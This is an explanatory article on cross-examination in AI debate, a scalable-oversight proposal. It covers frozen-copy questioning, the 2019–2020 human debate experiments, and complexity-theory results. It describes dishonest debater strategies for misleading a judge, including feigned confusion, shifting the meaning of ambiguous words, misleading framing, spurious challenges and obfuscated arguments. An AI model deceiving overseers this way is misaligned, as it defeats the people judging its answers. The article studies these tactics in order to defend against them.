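# Cross-examination and consistency enforcement in AI debate protocols

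## What AI debate is and what cross-examination adds

AI debate is a proposed way of training and checking AI systems in which two systems argue about a question and a judge who knows less than they do decides which of them won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Cross-examination, introduced two years later, lets a debater question a copy of its opponent restored to an earlier point in the debate, so the copy does not know what has happened since.

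Debate addresses a weakness in how developers train AI systems. Training pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. Someone who does not understand the science cannot tell the model how to improve the report, or even whether it is correct. *Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their research at OpenAI, compares this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Researchers call the search for better feedback "scalable oversight".

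Irving and colleagues motivate debate by considering tasks that are progressively harder for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They can't perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can judge them by watching. In still harder cases, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the judge to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaws, but its criticism might also be mistaken in a way the judge misses, so someone would have to criticise the criticism. Debate lets this continue until the judge knows enough to decide.

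In the simplest version both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The honest debater is the one defending the better answer, and the dishonest debater defends a worse one. (Theory papers call the debaters "provers" and the judge a "verifier".)

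Developers would normally train a model by having two copies of it debate each other, much as Go programs learn by playing against themselves. Beth Barnes told Daniel Filan, on his podcast AXRP, that the transcript of a single debate is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. She thinks debate is valuable as a training signal. If the method works, a model rewarded for winning for long enough ends up giving correct answers. After training, users can take the model's opening answer without running a debate.

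All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that only experiment can settle whether it holds in a particular setting, and their own experiment was small. The judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and two competing agents chose which pixels it saw. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. We can infer little from this about arguments in words, because neither agent could show the judge a false pixel or later claim to have meant a different one.

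### Recursion on one disputed claim

A debate can be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice now switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and a stronger debater would have opened with Hawaii. The judge sees one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and that path is evidence about the tree only if both debaters chose their moves well.

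Recursion makes this narrowing a rule, so that one disputed claim becomes the whole subject of the next round. Counting primes shows why the rule should favour the truth. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total, and says that four are in the first eight numbers and three in the last eight. The judge can check that four and three make seven. Bob knows that the second figure is wrong and disputes it. Alice splits it into two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the two. After two more splits, Alice is defending the claim that 9 is prime, and the judge works out that 9 is 3 times 3. Alice could have put her error elsewhere in the range, but she could not have removed it, because parts that add up to a wrong total cannot all be right.

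Four splits reduce a range of sixteen numbers to one, which the judge tests for primality. Forty splits would do the same for a range of about a trillion.

Barnes and colleagues included the same move in the human debates they ran on physics questions. Each debater writes a few claims, and the other raises objections to them. If a debater refuses to concede an objection, it can become the subject of a new round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

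### What cross-examination adds

Unlike a prime count, an ordinary word can change meaning between rounds, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose a letting agent tells a tenant that a flat is close to the station, so the tenant will not need a car. The station is four miles away. If the tenant disputes that the flat is close, the agent says "close" meant ten minutes by car. If the tenant instead disputes that they will not need a car, the agent says "close" meant within walking distance. The agent can defend either claim alone, but no single meaning of "close" supports both. Cross-examination prevents the agent from choosing a meaning after seeing the attack. The tenant asks "on foot or by car?" to a copy of the agent in the exact state the agent was in when describing the flat, before any challenge. The copy cannot know which answer will be convenient. If it answers "by car",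 the tenant disputes the claim about not needing a car, and if it answers "on foot", the tenant disputes the claim that the flat is close. If copies contradict each other or the agent, the tenant shows the judge the contradiction.

A developer can save an earlier copy of an AI system, which nobody can do with a person. Barnes told Filan that this was one of the things that made the debate mechanism "feel a lot more promising" to her. The saved copy is called the frozen copy, and the debater that has seen the whole exchange is called the live debater. Barnes and colleagues were hopeful about the method but thought some dishonest strategy might break it, probably one that mixes evasion with inconsistency.

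### Four meanings of one word

The literature uses "cross-examination" for at least four procedures, some of which are unrelated to catching a change of meaning. In the 2020 sense, the questioner asks a frozen copy of a debater about something the debater wrote. The copy is saved just after the debater wrote those words, and the questioner can quote the reply to the judge as part of its own argument.

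Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define cross-examination more broadly. The debaters and the judge may all question independent copies of either debater, and these copies cannot communicate. As in the earlier argument, copies that must agree without conferring may find it harder to lie. Their main protocol, however, uses the copies to make a fair random draw. The debaters work through a long procedure whose steps may depend on human judgment, such as whether a scientific study has a clear methodological flaw. Because people will disagree about that, one debater states a probability, say 75%, that the answer is yes. To turn the probability into a yes or a no, each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.9, the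 result is 0.6, which is below 0.75, so the debater records a yes. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is truly random and independent of the other, so neither debater can steer it alone. In this protocol, the copies' replies don't commit either debater to a claim or clarify what the opponent meant.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) still calls that protocol debate with cross-examination, but it uses "cross-examiner" in yet another sense, for the debater who may halt the procedure and dispute a stated probability.

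*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cross-examination" for a procedure that involves no copies of the debaters. One debater writes out a whole computation, including all intermediate results. The other points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of a million elementary operations, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits: 20 to identify the operation the objector picked, one for its claimed result and two for its inputs. "Step checking" is a clearer name for this procedure. The shared name probably goes back to the 2023 definition of cross-examination, which combined two permissions: debaters could question copies, and the judge could read only part of the transcript. Step checking needs only the second. It also needs a computation short enough for somebody to write out in full,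 so it doesn't work for the halving of the prime count, where the computation is too long.

Elsewhere the word has its courtroom meaning of follow-up questions to someone who is still in the room. In American policy debate, a member of the opposing team questions each speaker for three minutes after each opening speech, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026). In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one language model questions another about a factual claim for up to five turns and then declares the claim correct or incorrect. The questioned model sees the earlier exchange each time it answers. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a related system that derives yes-or-no questions from a model's explanation of an answer and checks whether the replies match those the explanation would predict. Neither system involves an opponent defending a rival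 answer.

Unlike a live opponent, a frozen copy has no access to anything said after its own statement, so it can't see where the questions are heading and fit its replies to them. From here on, "cross-examination" means questioning a frozen copy unless stated otherwise.

### Polynomial and exponential size, PSPACE and NEXP

Theorists measure a debate protocol by the hardest problems it lets a judge with limited time settle. They sort problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the question, *n*. The number of steps is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is one million, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Roughly, a computer could solve problems that take a polynomial number of steps, but no computer will ever solve those that take an exponential number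 once *n* is large.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time once somebody supplies one. Irving and colleagues match these classes to ways of using a judge. If the judge has to answer alone, the method reaches P. If a single AI system proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the method reaches NP. Now let Alice make a statement *x* and Bob a reply *y*. Write *H* for the judge's verdict on the question *q*, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. Alice can force a win exactly when

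∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when some opening of hers beats every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and, as far as anyone knows, makes harder problems accessible. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the question, the method reaches PSPACE.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes up to 2ⁿ. Going through the numbers one by one takes exponential time, but the running count never needs more than about *n* binary digits. Another is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues prove that for any PSPACE problem there is a polynomial-time judge under whom perfect play in the debate gives the right answer. Plain debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. As Barnes and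 colleagues point out, the transcript can be no longer than what the judge can read, so a computer with enough memory for one transcript could search through all possible debates, one after another, and work out who wins.

NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and those solutions can themselves be exponentially long. One example is whether three colours are enough for 2¹⁰⁰ tiles when a short rule determines which pairs must differ in colour. A solution assigns a colour to every tile, so it is too long to write down. A judge can ask about only a few tiles, and a dishonest debater could invent colours to suit each question. Frozen copies of the debater make that harder, because a copy asked about one tile doesn't see which other tiles the judge has asked about. For this kind of reason, Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination takes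 debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP includes PSPACE, and theorists generally expect it to be strictly larger, though nobody has proved that.

Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues use the complexity classes only as analogies, since they do not expect any trainable system to solve everything in PSPACE. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Barnes showed in 2020 that the protocols of the time would fail when the debaters were equally strong and had limited computing power. They would fail because of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate.

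## Debates between people in 2019 and 2020

Proofs about debate assume perfect debaters. To find out how real ones behave, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people in the second half of 2019. People who understood a subject stood in for very capable AI systems, and people who did not understand it acted as judges. If people could win dishonestly under some set of rules, a model trained to win probably could too.

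The team ran debates, looked for the trick that let the dishonest side win, changed the rules to block it, and ran more debates. The fix for the first failure helped to expose the last one.

### From crowd workers to a 90% target

In the first debates, two people took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare their verdicts with two baselines. The easier baseline was how often judges picked the right answer before seeing any argument. To be more useful than hearing from one expert, debate also had to beat the harder baseline, which was how often judges picked the right answer after reading a single explanation that might support either the correct answer or a wrong one.

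The workers tried to finish as fast as possible, and screening for smart ones did not fully solve this. The team also suspected that judges needed to interact with the debaters, so they switched to better judges who could do that. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Barnes and colleagues then gave up the statistical comparisons and aimed for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They also wanted everyone involved to feel that the dishonest side was at a basic disadvantage. A high target takes fewer verdicts to test than a small improvement. Distinguishing a judge who is right 55% of the time from one who is guessing takes hundreds of verdicts, while about a dozen are usually enough if the judge is right 90% of the time.

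The team also changed the subject matter. They had tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full but the judge could see only in limited quotations. They settled on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful understanding but little mathematics, because the concepts themselves are unfamiliar to the judge. One problem asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing.

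Good questions were hard to find because attentive judges had to get them wrong often, while debaters had to get them right reliably by understanding the physics rather than by having seen the result. A question about slinkies failed because videos showed clearly what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. Several other questions proved unsuitable when the team wrote the dishonest arguments and realised that a different answer was quite reasonable.

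### Evasive answers and control of the framing

Debate works only if the honest debater can force attention onto the flaw in the opponent's case. In free-text debates, honest debaters often couldn't do this because nothing obliged the dishonest debater to answer. In one exchange about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater replied, "What do you mean by the density varying?", suggested one possible meaning, and added a new question. Barnes and colleagues say the dishonest debater was pretending to be confused to gain time and take control of the debate.

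Dishonest debaters also ignored questions, or complained that a question was too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. Often both sides just repeated the most persuasive part of their case in slightly different words.

A judge with better reading comprehension might not have done much better. Barnes asked Filan to imagine listening to two physicists discuss a problem he didn't understand at all, each claiming that the other had made a mistake. However closely he listened, he couldn't tell which accusation to pursue. Because the debaters can tell, the rules should use their knowledge to decide where the debate goes next.

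The team considered formal styles of argument and advance commitments, and ended up with recursion on a disputed claim. Under the rules in place by the end of 2019, both debaters write an argument of two to four claims, which must fit into 250 characters together with the statement it supports. Each then objects to the other's argument, with 250 characters for all their objections. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. Debaters therefore can't ignore an objection, because they must either concede it or risk the whole debate on it. The debate ends when no challenged objection remains or it reaches a fixed depth. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater pick which objection to pursue, to make the test harder for the honest debater.

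In the second failure, a debater gained control of how the judge approached the question, without needing to evade. The dishonest argument often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. With the ice cube, for instance, a debater might say that the air escapes and that what remains takes up less room. Both claims are true, but they wrongly suggest that the water level falls because they draw the judge's attention to total volume when weight is what matters. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack such a case than when they built their own.

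The fix was to have both debaters write at the same time, make a positive case, and be allowed to attack the other's. This symmetry also dealt with worries about an advantage to whoever speaks first or last. Symmetry alone does not defeat a set of true claims that leave a false impression, since there is no false claim to dispute, so the 2019 rules also let a debater object to the structure of an argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) made this part of every round by adding a question about which answer is better given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can make that question the subject of the next round.

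### Ambiguity after recursion

Recursion made evasion harder but ambiguity more damaging. The judge now decided a debate on one narrow claim, read with little of its context, so the result could depend on exactly what a phrase meant. The dishonest debater could pick a meaning after seeing the attack, as the letting agent did with "close". In the physics debates, the ambiguous phrase was "the iceberg", which could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it.

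The judge can't rule against everyone who is vague, because an honest debater with 250 characters will be vague too. The honest debater could ask for clarification or tell the judge that the opponent used a different meaning earlier. Both use up characters, and the second is hard for a judge to follow. Barnes and colleagues found that this sometimes worked but not reliably, even though volume and displacement are fairly simple ideas.

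Barnes first considered having debaters write down in advance every claim they might want to use. She told Filan she gave this up because nobody can list everything they might need to say to a hostile questioner. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge, and this became cross-examination.

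### Backtracking and teams of two

Nobody can restore a person to an earlier state, so Barnes and colleagues looked for rules that would give people roughly the same incentives.

One method was backtracking in good faith. Suppose debater A asks about something B wrote in round 2, and B's answer is not what A expected. The debate goes back to round 2, B confirms how they will answer that question, and the two replay the debate from there, with A free to make different moves. Once a debate finishes without backtracking, both sides have correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, as if both had committed to those answers at the start.

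The method relies on cooperation between opponents. A debater who expects to lose could keep the debate from finishing by repeatedly sending it back. Even without sabotage, if every round led to one restart, each extra round would roughly double the length of play. The debaters also have to tell each other in advance what they mean, to avoid constant surprises. Barnes and colleagues thought this reliance on cooperation was acceptable as long as the aim was only to imitate a mechanism that would work between AI systems without good faith.

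The other method used teams of two and did not depend on good faith in the same way. A and B debate while their partners, A* and B*, wait outside. A and B may write as many notes as they like about what they mean, which both of them can read but the judge can't. If A suspects that B has changed an answer to suit the current state of the debate, A can challenge it. B* then reads the debate and notes only up to the statement in question, and answers the same question B did. A* reads everything so far and sees both answers without knowing who wrote which. If A* correctly identifies B*'s answer, team A wins the whole debate.

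The letting agent example shows why this should work. When the tenant disputes that the flat is close to the station, the agent says that "close" meant by car. The agent's partner has read only the original claim, that the flat is close and the tenant won't need a car, and naturally answers "on foot". The tenant's partner has followed the argument, knows that the agent now needs the answer "by car", and can infer that "on foot" came from the agent's partner. If the agent had meant one thing all along and said so in the notes, the two answers would match, and the tenant's partner could only guess which was whose.

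A human partner is a poor substitute for a frozen copy of a model. The copy has all the information the model had when it made a statement, whereas B's partner, B*, has only the transcript and B's notes. An honest team can therefore contradict itself because the notes were incomplete.

### Objections to the team challenge

Readers of the post by Barnes and colleagues soon found ways to abuse the challenge. A blind guess between two answers is right, and so wins the debate, half the time. One commenter pointed out that a team should challenge as soon as it thinks its chance of convincing the judge has dropped below 50%, even if a wrong guess means losing. If the honest side would otherwise win 95% of debates, a dishonest team that always challenges cuts this to 50%, far below the 90% target. If wrong guesses carry no penalty, the honest side wins slightly less than half. Another commenter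 replied that this was a fatal flaw, and that a spurious challenge should have only a tiny chance of success.

Requiring five correct guesses in a row would reduce a blind guesser's chance of success to about 3%. But a partner who can spot the changed answer 80% of the time would get five in a row only about a third of the time, so most justified challenges would fail.

The commenter who raised the 50% point also noticed that a challenge passes information to a partner, because A* reads the whole debate. A team that has two conflicting answers might call a challenge just to tell its partner which to prefer. Allowing only one challenge per debate would create another problem, since the dishonest team could use it early to deny it to the honest team.

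The commenter who saw a fatal flaw in the rule proposed a replacement without the guessing. A asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, B answers it, B* answers it from B's notes up to that point, and A wins outright if the answers differ. This doesn't use A*, so B can still challenge A later. The commenter saw a weakness here too, since A could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that an honest B and B* would have a good chance of disagreeing.

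Participants then discussed what else a yes-or-no rule would lose. A person reading two full answers can see that "dog" and "canine" are the same answer, and can also notice a difference that matters. With yes-or-no questions, B and B* could agree to always say "yes". Flipping the question at random for one of them ("is it a dog?" for one, "is it not a dog?" for the other) would defeat this unless they could detect the flip. A could also word the question so that "yes" damaged B's case.

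Another reader worried that B* might predict how the debate would go and match B's convenient answer. They preferred to have A question B directly as soon as A suspected an ambiguity, even if A then had to abandon one line of attack and start another.

In Barnes and Christiano's December version of the team method, cross-examination questions go to the opponent's partner, who has seen the debate only up to the original statement. This version has no guessing contest, which removes the free coin toss and the leak to A*. It also gives debaters a reason to write clear notes. The abstruse question remains a problem, though a smaller one if the judge weighs a contradiction as evidence and it doesn't end the debate automatically.

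### Rules and judges in 2020

The team kept changing the rules in 2020. If a randomly selected debater chose the next claim to dispute, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and the debate might never end. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, because exposing the mistake wins the points back. A dishonest debater facing a correct argument loses points each time and has no mistake to expose. Barnes told Filan that stalling worried the team as much as losing, since debates that always end in a draw are useless.

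Barnes and Christiano also stopped asking judges whether a claim was true, because some claims have no clear truth value ("the king of France is bald"), and asked which of two answers was better. Questions about probabilities needed a further change. Suppose the honest estimate is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever figure was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced the win with a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily. On a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 over the honest one in each of those 98 cases, roughly 2 in total, but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, roughly 10.6 in total, so honesty scores better overall.

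Judges recruited through the online platform Positly gave poor verdicts, apparently in part because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team introduced a short test and accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition kept out people who might solve the debate question unaided. A "question-definer", who never saw the debate, settled what the original problem meant so that debaters did not spend time arguing over its wording.

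In August 2020 Barnes advertised for outsiders to attack the protocol. She wanted people who knew physics well, were very good at argument and deception, and believed that some dishonest strategy should win. They would face trained honest debaters, to whom OpenAI offered $30 an hour. Judges selected through Mechanical Turk would have five minutes to judge the final round. If the outsiders found no flaws in the mechanism, she planned to bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The advertisement came before the tests, so it contains no results.

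### The evidence for cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. They did not report win rates for it, the number of debates, or a comparison between debates with and without it. They also did not say whether any version of the rules reached 90%, and they said they had not tested the team method. Barnes and Christiano's December account lists problems and solutions but also gives no accuracy figures.

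Most of the testing was also internal. The people who wrote the rules helped judge whether they worked, and Barnes played both sides in at least one debate. She told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, which she described as fiddling around with people playing the game strategically.

Debates between people are much better at finding failures in a protocol than at confirming fixes. A single debate in which a dishonest debater escapes by pretending not to understand shows that the rules allow it, but a few in which cross-examination cornered someone can't show that no strategy defeats cross-examination, particularly when the debaters knew what it was for. Barnes seems to have had a similar view. She counted ambiguity among the problems the team thought it had fixed by changing the mechanism, but she also said that a protocol should not be trusted with powerful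 AI just because people had tried and failed to break it. For that she wanted arguments that rule out whole classes of strategy. By then the team had found obfuscated arguments, a problem that no change of rules seemed to fix.

The debates also did not test what happens when both debaters are dishonest. The design always included one debater who was honest throughout, and the rules told the judge to assume this. Both AI debaters may be dishonest early in training, and Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty would give them little reason to become slightly more honest. A commenter suggested that the more blatant liar would tend to get caught first, which would push training toward honesty. The commenter added that this depends on judges rewarding a debater who is right about a minor point, because a cornered liar will argue that the point is irrelevant.

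Later studies of debate returned to reading comprehension and measured judges against a baseline. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found no benefit. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) was more favourable to debate. Its debaters could show the judge verified quotations from a text the judge had not read, and its baseline was a single expert arguing for one answer. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a similar comparison with competitive debaters from New York University. Verified quotations stop a debater from misreporting the text, but they don't pin down what a debater means by its own words, so these studies don't fill the gap left by the OpenAI debates.

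## How questioning a frozen copy exposes a shifting answer

Partners and backtracking were substitutes for a simpler rule that Barnes and colleagues wrote for AI debaters. The rule does not depend on either side acting in good faith, because a developer can restore an AI debater to its exact earlier state.

### The 2020 rule

Instead of writing an argument in a round, a debater may cross-examine, which works like this:

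1. The questioner picks something its opponent wrote earlier. It can be a claim, an objection or an answer to a previous cross-examination question.
2. The questioner writes a question about that text, in at most 200 characters.
3. Whoever runs the debate restores the opponent to the moment just after it wrote the text.
4. This frozen copy answers in at most 200 characters.
5. The questioner may put the question to further fresh copies a moderate number of times. Barnes and colleagues suggest ten.
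6. The questioner picks one exchange and shows it to the judge in place of an argument of its own. The transcript names the debater who answered.

Ten questions and answers can run to 4,000 characters, of which the judge reads at most 400. This saves the judge time, but a dishonest questioner can also choose among the ten answers to make an honest opponent look inconsistent.

The nine exchanges that the judge never sees can matter more than the one it does, because the questioner learns from them what the opponent will say it meant. The questioner can then decide which of the opponent's claims to dispute. The rules allow this private questioning after the debaters write their arguments and before they write their objections.

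Barnes, interviewed by Filan (2021), defined a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said it meant if asked right after writing it. This holds a debater to more than its exact words. The 2020 rules also let debaters number a piece of text and refer back to it, and the judge can trust that the number points to the original wording. This prevents misquotation, but a debater can still quote itself accurately and change what it says the words mean.

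The definition doesn't cover the opening question of the debate, because that question comes from a person and there is no copy of that person to restore. In the comments on the post by Barnes and colleagues, someone suggested a question like "should I eat for dinner whatever you think I should eat?" The reply was that a snapshot of the questioner could not say whether this is the same question as "should I eat potatoes?" A frozen copy can't settle what a question means when that depends on something the copy is unable to know.

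### One claim with two readings

The ambiguity trick has the same structure whatever the subject. To get the judge to accept a false conclusion, Y, a dishonest debater offers an ambiguous claim, X, and argues that X is true and that X implies Y. But X is true only on a reading that doesn't imply Y, and the reading that would imply Y is false. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

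In the letting agent's case, X is "the flat is close to the station" and Y is "you will not need a car".

| What "close" means | Is the flat close? | Would that make a car unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes by car | Yes | No |
| Walking distance | No | Yes |

Each row contains a "no", so the argument fails on either reading. But the tenant can dispute only one column, and the agent then chooses whichever row has a "yes" in that column.

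### Why asking the live debater is not enough

The tenant could ask the agent what "close" means before choosing what to dispute. Barnes and colleagues agree that when X has only two readings, asking may be all the honest debater needs. The difficulty starts when the debaters can't specify what X means in text short enough for the judge to read.

Their example is the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg", for an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it. "The iceberg" may or may not include the air. "Displacement due to" may mean the volume the iceberg takes up under the waterline, or the displacement its weight causes. Weight can mean mass times gravity, or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the buoyancy of the surrounding air. The displaced substance could be water, air or both. If these choices are independent, the phrase has eighteen readings (two for the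 iceberg, three for the measure and three for the substance). Telling them apart takes up to five yes-or-no questions, and at 200 characters each, the questions alone could be four times as long as the 250-character argument they are about. Each further ambiguous phrase would need its own questions.

If the debaters settle only some of the choices, the dishonest debater can still exploit the rest. One commenter compared this to a guessing game in which you think of a word and other people narrow it down with questions. A cheat plays without choosing a word, giving whatever answer leaves the most words open while staying consistent with earlier answers.

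Barnes and colleagues also describe a case in which clarifying questions can't work even in principle. Two debaters disagree about the result of a very long computation. At any step, the computer's memory holds far more than the judge can read, so the debaters can only describe it loosely. The dishonest debater describes the memory at the start, the middle and the end, and the honest debater has to say which half contains the mistake.

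In the first round, the honest debater can find the faulty half with one question. The memory that really follows from the start differs from any memory that would lead to the false result in at least one bit (a single 0 or 1), so the honest debater asks for that bit's value at the midpoint and disputes whichever half the answer doesn't fit. After two rounds, though, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all loosely described. An enormous number of middles fit some reading of the start, and an enormous number fit some reading of the end. Even if no middle fits both, no list of questions short enough for the judge will show which half is at fault.

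Telling the judge that the opponent has changed its meaning takes up nearly all of the 250-character allowance. The sample complaint that Barnes and colleagues wrote for the iceberg example is about 220 characters long.

### Commit or contradict

Because a frozen copy can't tell which reading will turn out to be convenient, the dishonest debater has only two options.

The opponent can have all its copies give the same answer. The honest debater then treats that answer as if the opponent had written it down at the start, and disputes any claim that is false under that interpretation.

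If the copies give different answers, the honest debater keeps questioning fresh copies until one contradicts what the live debater is now saying, then shows the judge that exchange. Suppose more than half of the copies would say "walking distance", while the live debater insists on "by car". The chance that ten fresh copies all fail to say "walking distance" is less than one in a thousand.

The honest debater can therefore argue against the copies' most common answer as though it were a commitment, even if the copies aren't perfectly consistent. In the long computation, it narrows the dispute to a single step with few enough bits for the judge to check. If the live debater states the bits that its copies usually give, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it changes a bit to make the step come out right, the honest debater asks copies frozen at the start of the debate about that bit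 and can soon show a contradiction.

Questioning a frozen copy should not trap honest debaters, because a sound argument has at least one reading on which every part of it is true. A copy of the honest debater can work out that reading from the argument alone, without knowing what came later, whereas copies of a dishonest debater have no such reading to settle on. A commenter asked Barnes and colleagues whether an honest debater might still get into trouble by using one term in two ways, so that *x* is 2 in one place and 4 in another because it has been squared. The commenter thought that showing the judge the surrounding context would probably resolve the confusion.

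Cross-examination also has uses beyond dealing with ambiguity. A debater can ask about claims before the main argument begins, and the judge can take as true whatever both sides accept. A debater can also use it to make an opponent take a position on a subject they have been avoiding.

### Example: the primes between 5 and 10

In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The honest debater objects, and the next round covers the numbers up to 10, where the dishonest debater claims there are five primes and the honest debater says there are four.

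To defend the answer of five, the dishonest debater splits the range again and claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". That leaves three for the numbers up to 5, which is correct (2, 3 and 5). If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the second part does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice, so the two counts can't be added to get five. If it excludes 5, the parts don't overlap, but 7 is the only prime in the second part.

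Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater can wait to see which step the honest debater disputes before choosing an answer. If the honest debater disputes the count of two, the dishonest debater answers "5 and 7". If the honest debater disputes the addition, the dishonest debater answers that the second range obviously starts after 5.

In the example, the honest debater asks a frozen copy to define "between 5 and 10" using <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater therefore disputes the count, and the next round is about whether that range contains two primes or one. The judge sees the copy's definition next to the claim and only has to check 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have disputed the structure of the argument, which is the step from the two counts to the total of five.

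This example doesn't strictly need a frozen copy, because the honest debater noticed the ambiguity straight away and asked about it before choosing an objection. A live debater wouldn't have known then which objection was coming either. The copy matters more if the honest debater notices late. Suppose the debate has already moved on to the count of two when the dishonest debater says that it means 5 and 7. A live debater now has every reason to include 5, but a copy from the earlier round doesn't know that the addition is safe from attack.

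Noticing late is still risky. If the copy also says that 5 is included, there is no contradiction to show, the count of two is correct, and the honest debater has disputed the wrong claim. So whenever it can, the honest debater should question the copy before choosing which claim to dispute. Otherwise it has to know in advance what the copy would say.

### Example: the iceberg's displacement

The second example comes from the physics debates. The dishonest debater says that the iceberg floats lower once its air has escaped, so it displaces more water and the tub overflows.

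Invented numbers make the trick easier to follow. Suppose an iceberg has 100 litres of ice, weighing 92 kilograms, and a 20-litre air bubble entirely below the waterline. It displaces its own weight in water, 92 litres, so 72 litres of ice and 20 litres of air are underwater. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 92 litres of ice are underwater. The ice alone now displaces 92 litres instead of 72, but the whole object displaces 92 litres both before and after, so the water level doesn't change.

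Barnes and colleagues have the honest debater ask a frozen copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air below the waterline or only to the ice. They then go through three cases.

If the copy usually answers that it means only the ice, the displacement does increase. The honest debater then disputes that this makes the water spill over. Water spills only if the total displacement increases, and an increase for the ice alone doesn't show that.

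If the copy usually answers that it means the ice and the air, an increase would make the water rise. But the honest debater disputes that there was an increase, and points out that the air escaped instead of sinking lower in the water.

In the last case, the copy refuses to answer or says that neither option is right. Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater can rephrase the question to address the copy's complaint and, if that fails, quote the reply to the judge as evidence that the opponent is being evasive. They are less confident here ("we hope") than in the other two cases, where they say the honest debater should be able to win reliably.

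"Neither" can be a good answer, since the question offers two readings of a phrase that has many more. A debater who meant the displacement caused by the iceberg's weight would be right to reject both. The judge, who doesn't know much physics, has to work out whether the question left out the intended meaning or the copy is evading it.

### What has to hold for this to work

In the two examples, the honest debater can ask its question before choosing what to dispute. In the long computation, the mistake could be anywhere in a stretch with far too many bits to ask about, so the debater has to choose a half by predicting what the copies would say. Barnes and colleagues assume it can make this prediction because both debaters are copies of one model, so each knows everything the other knows, including how often the other would give each answer.

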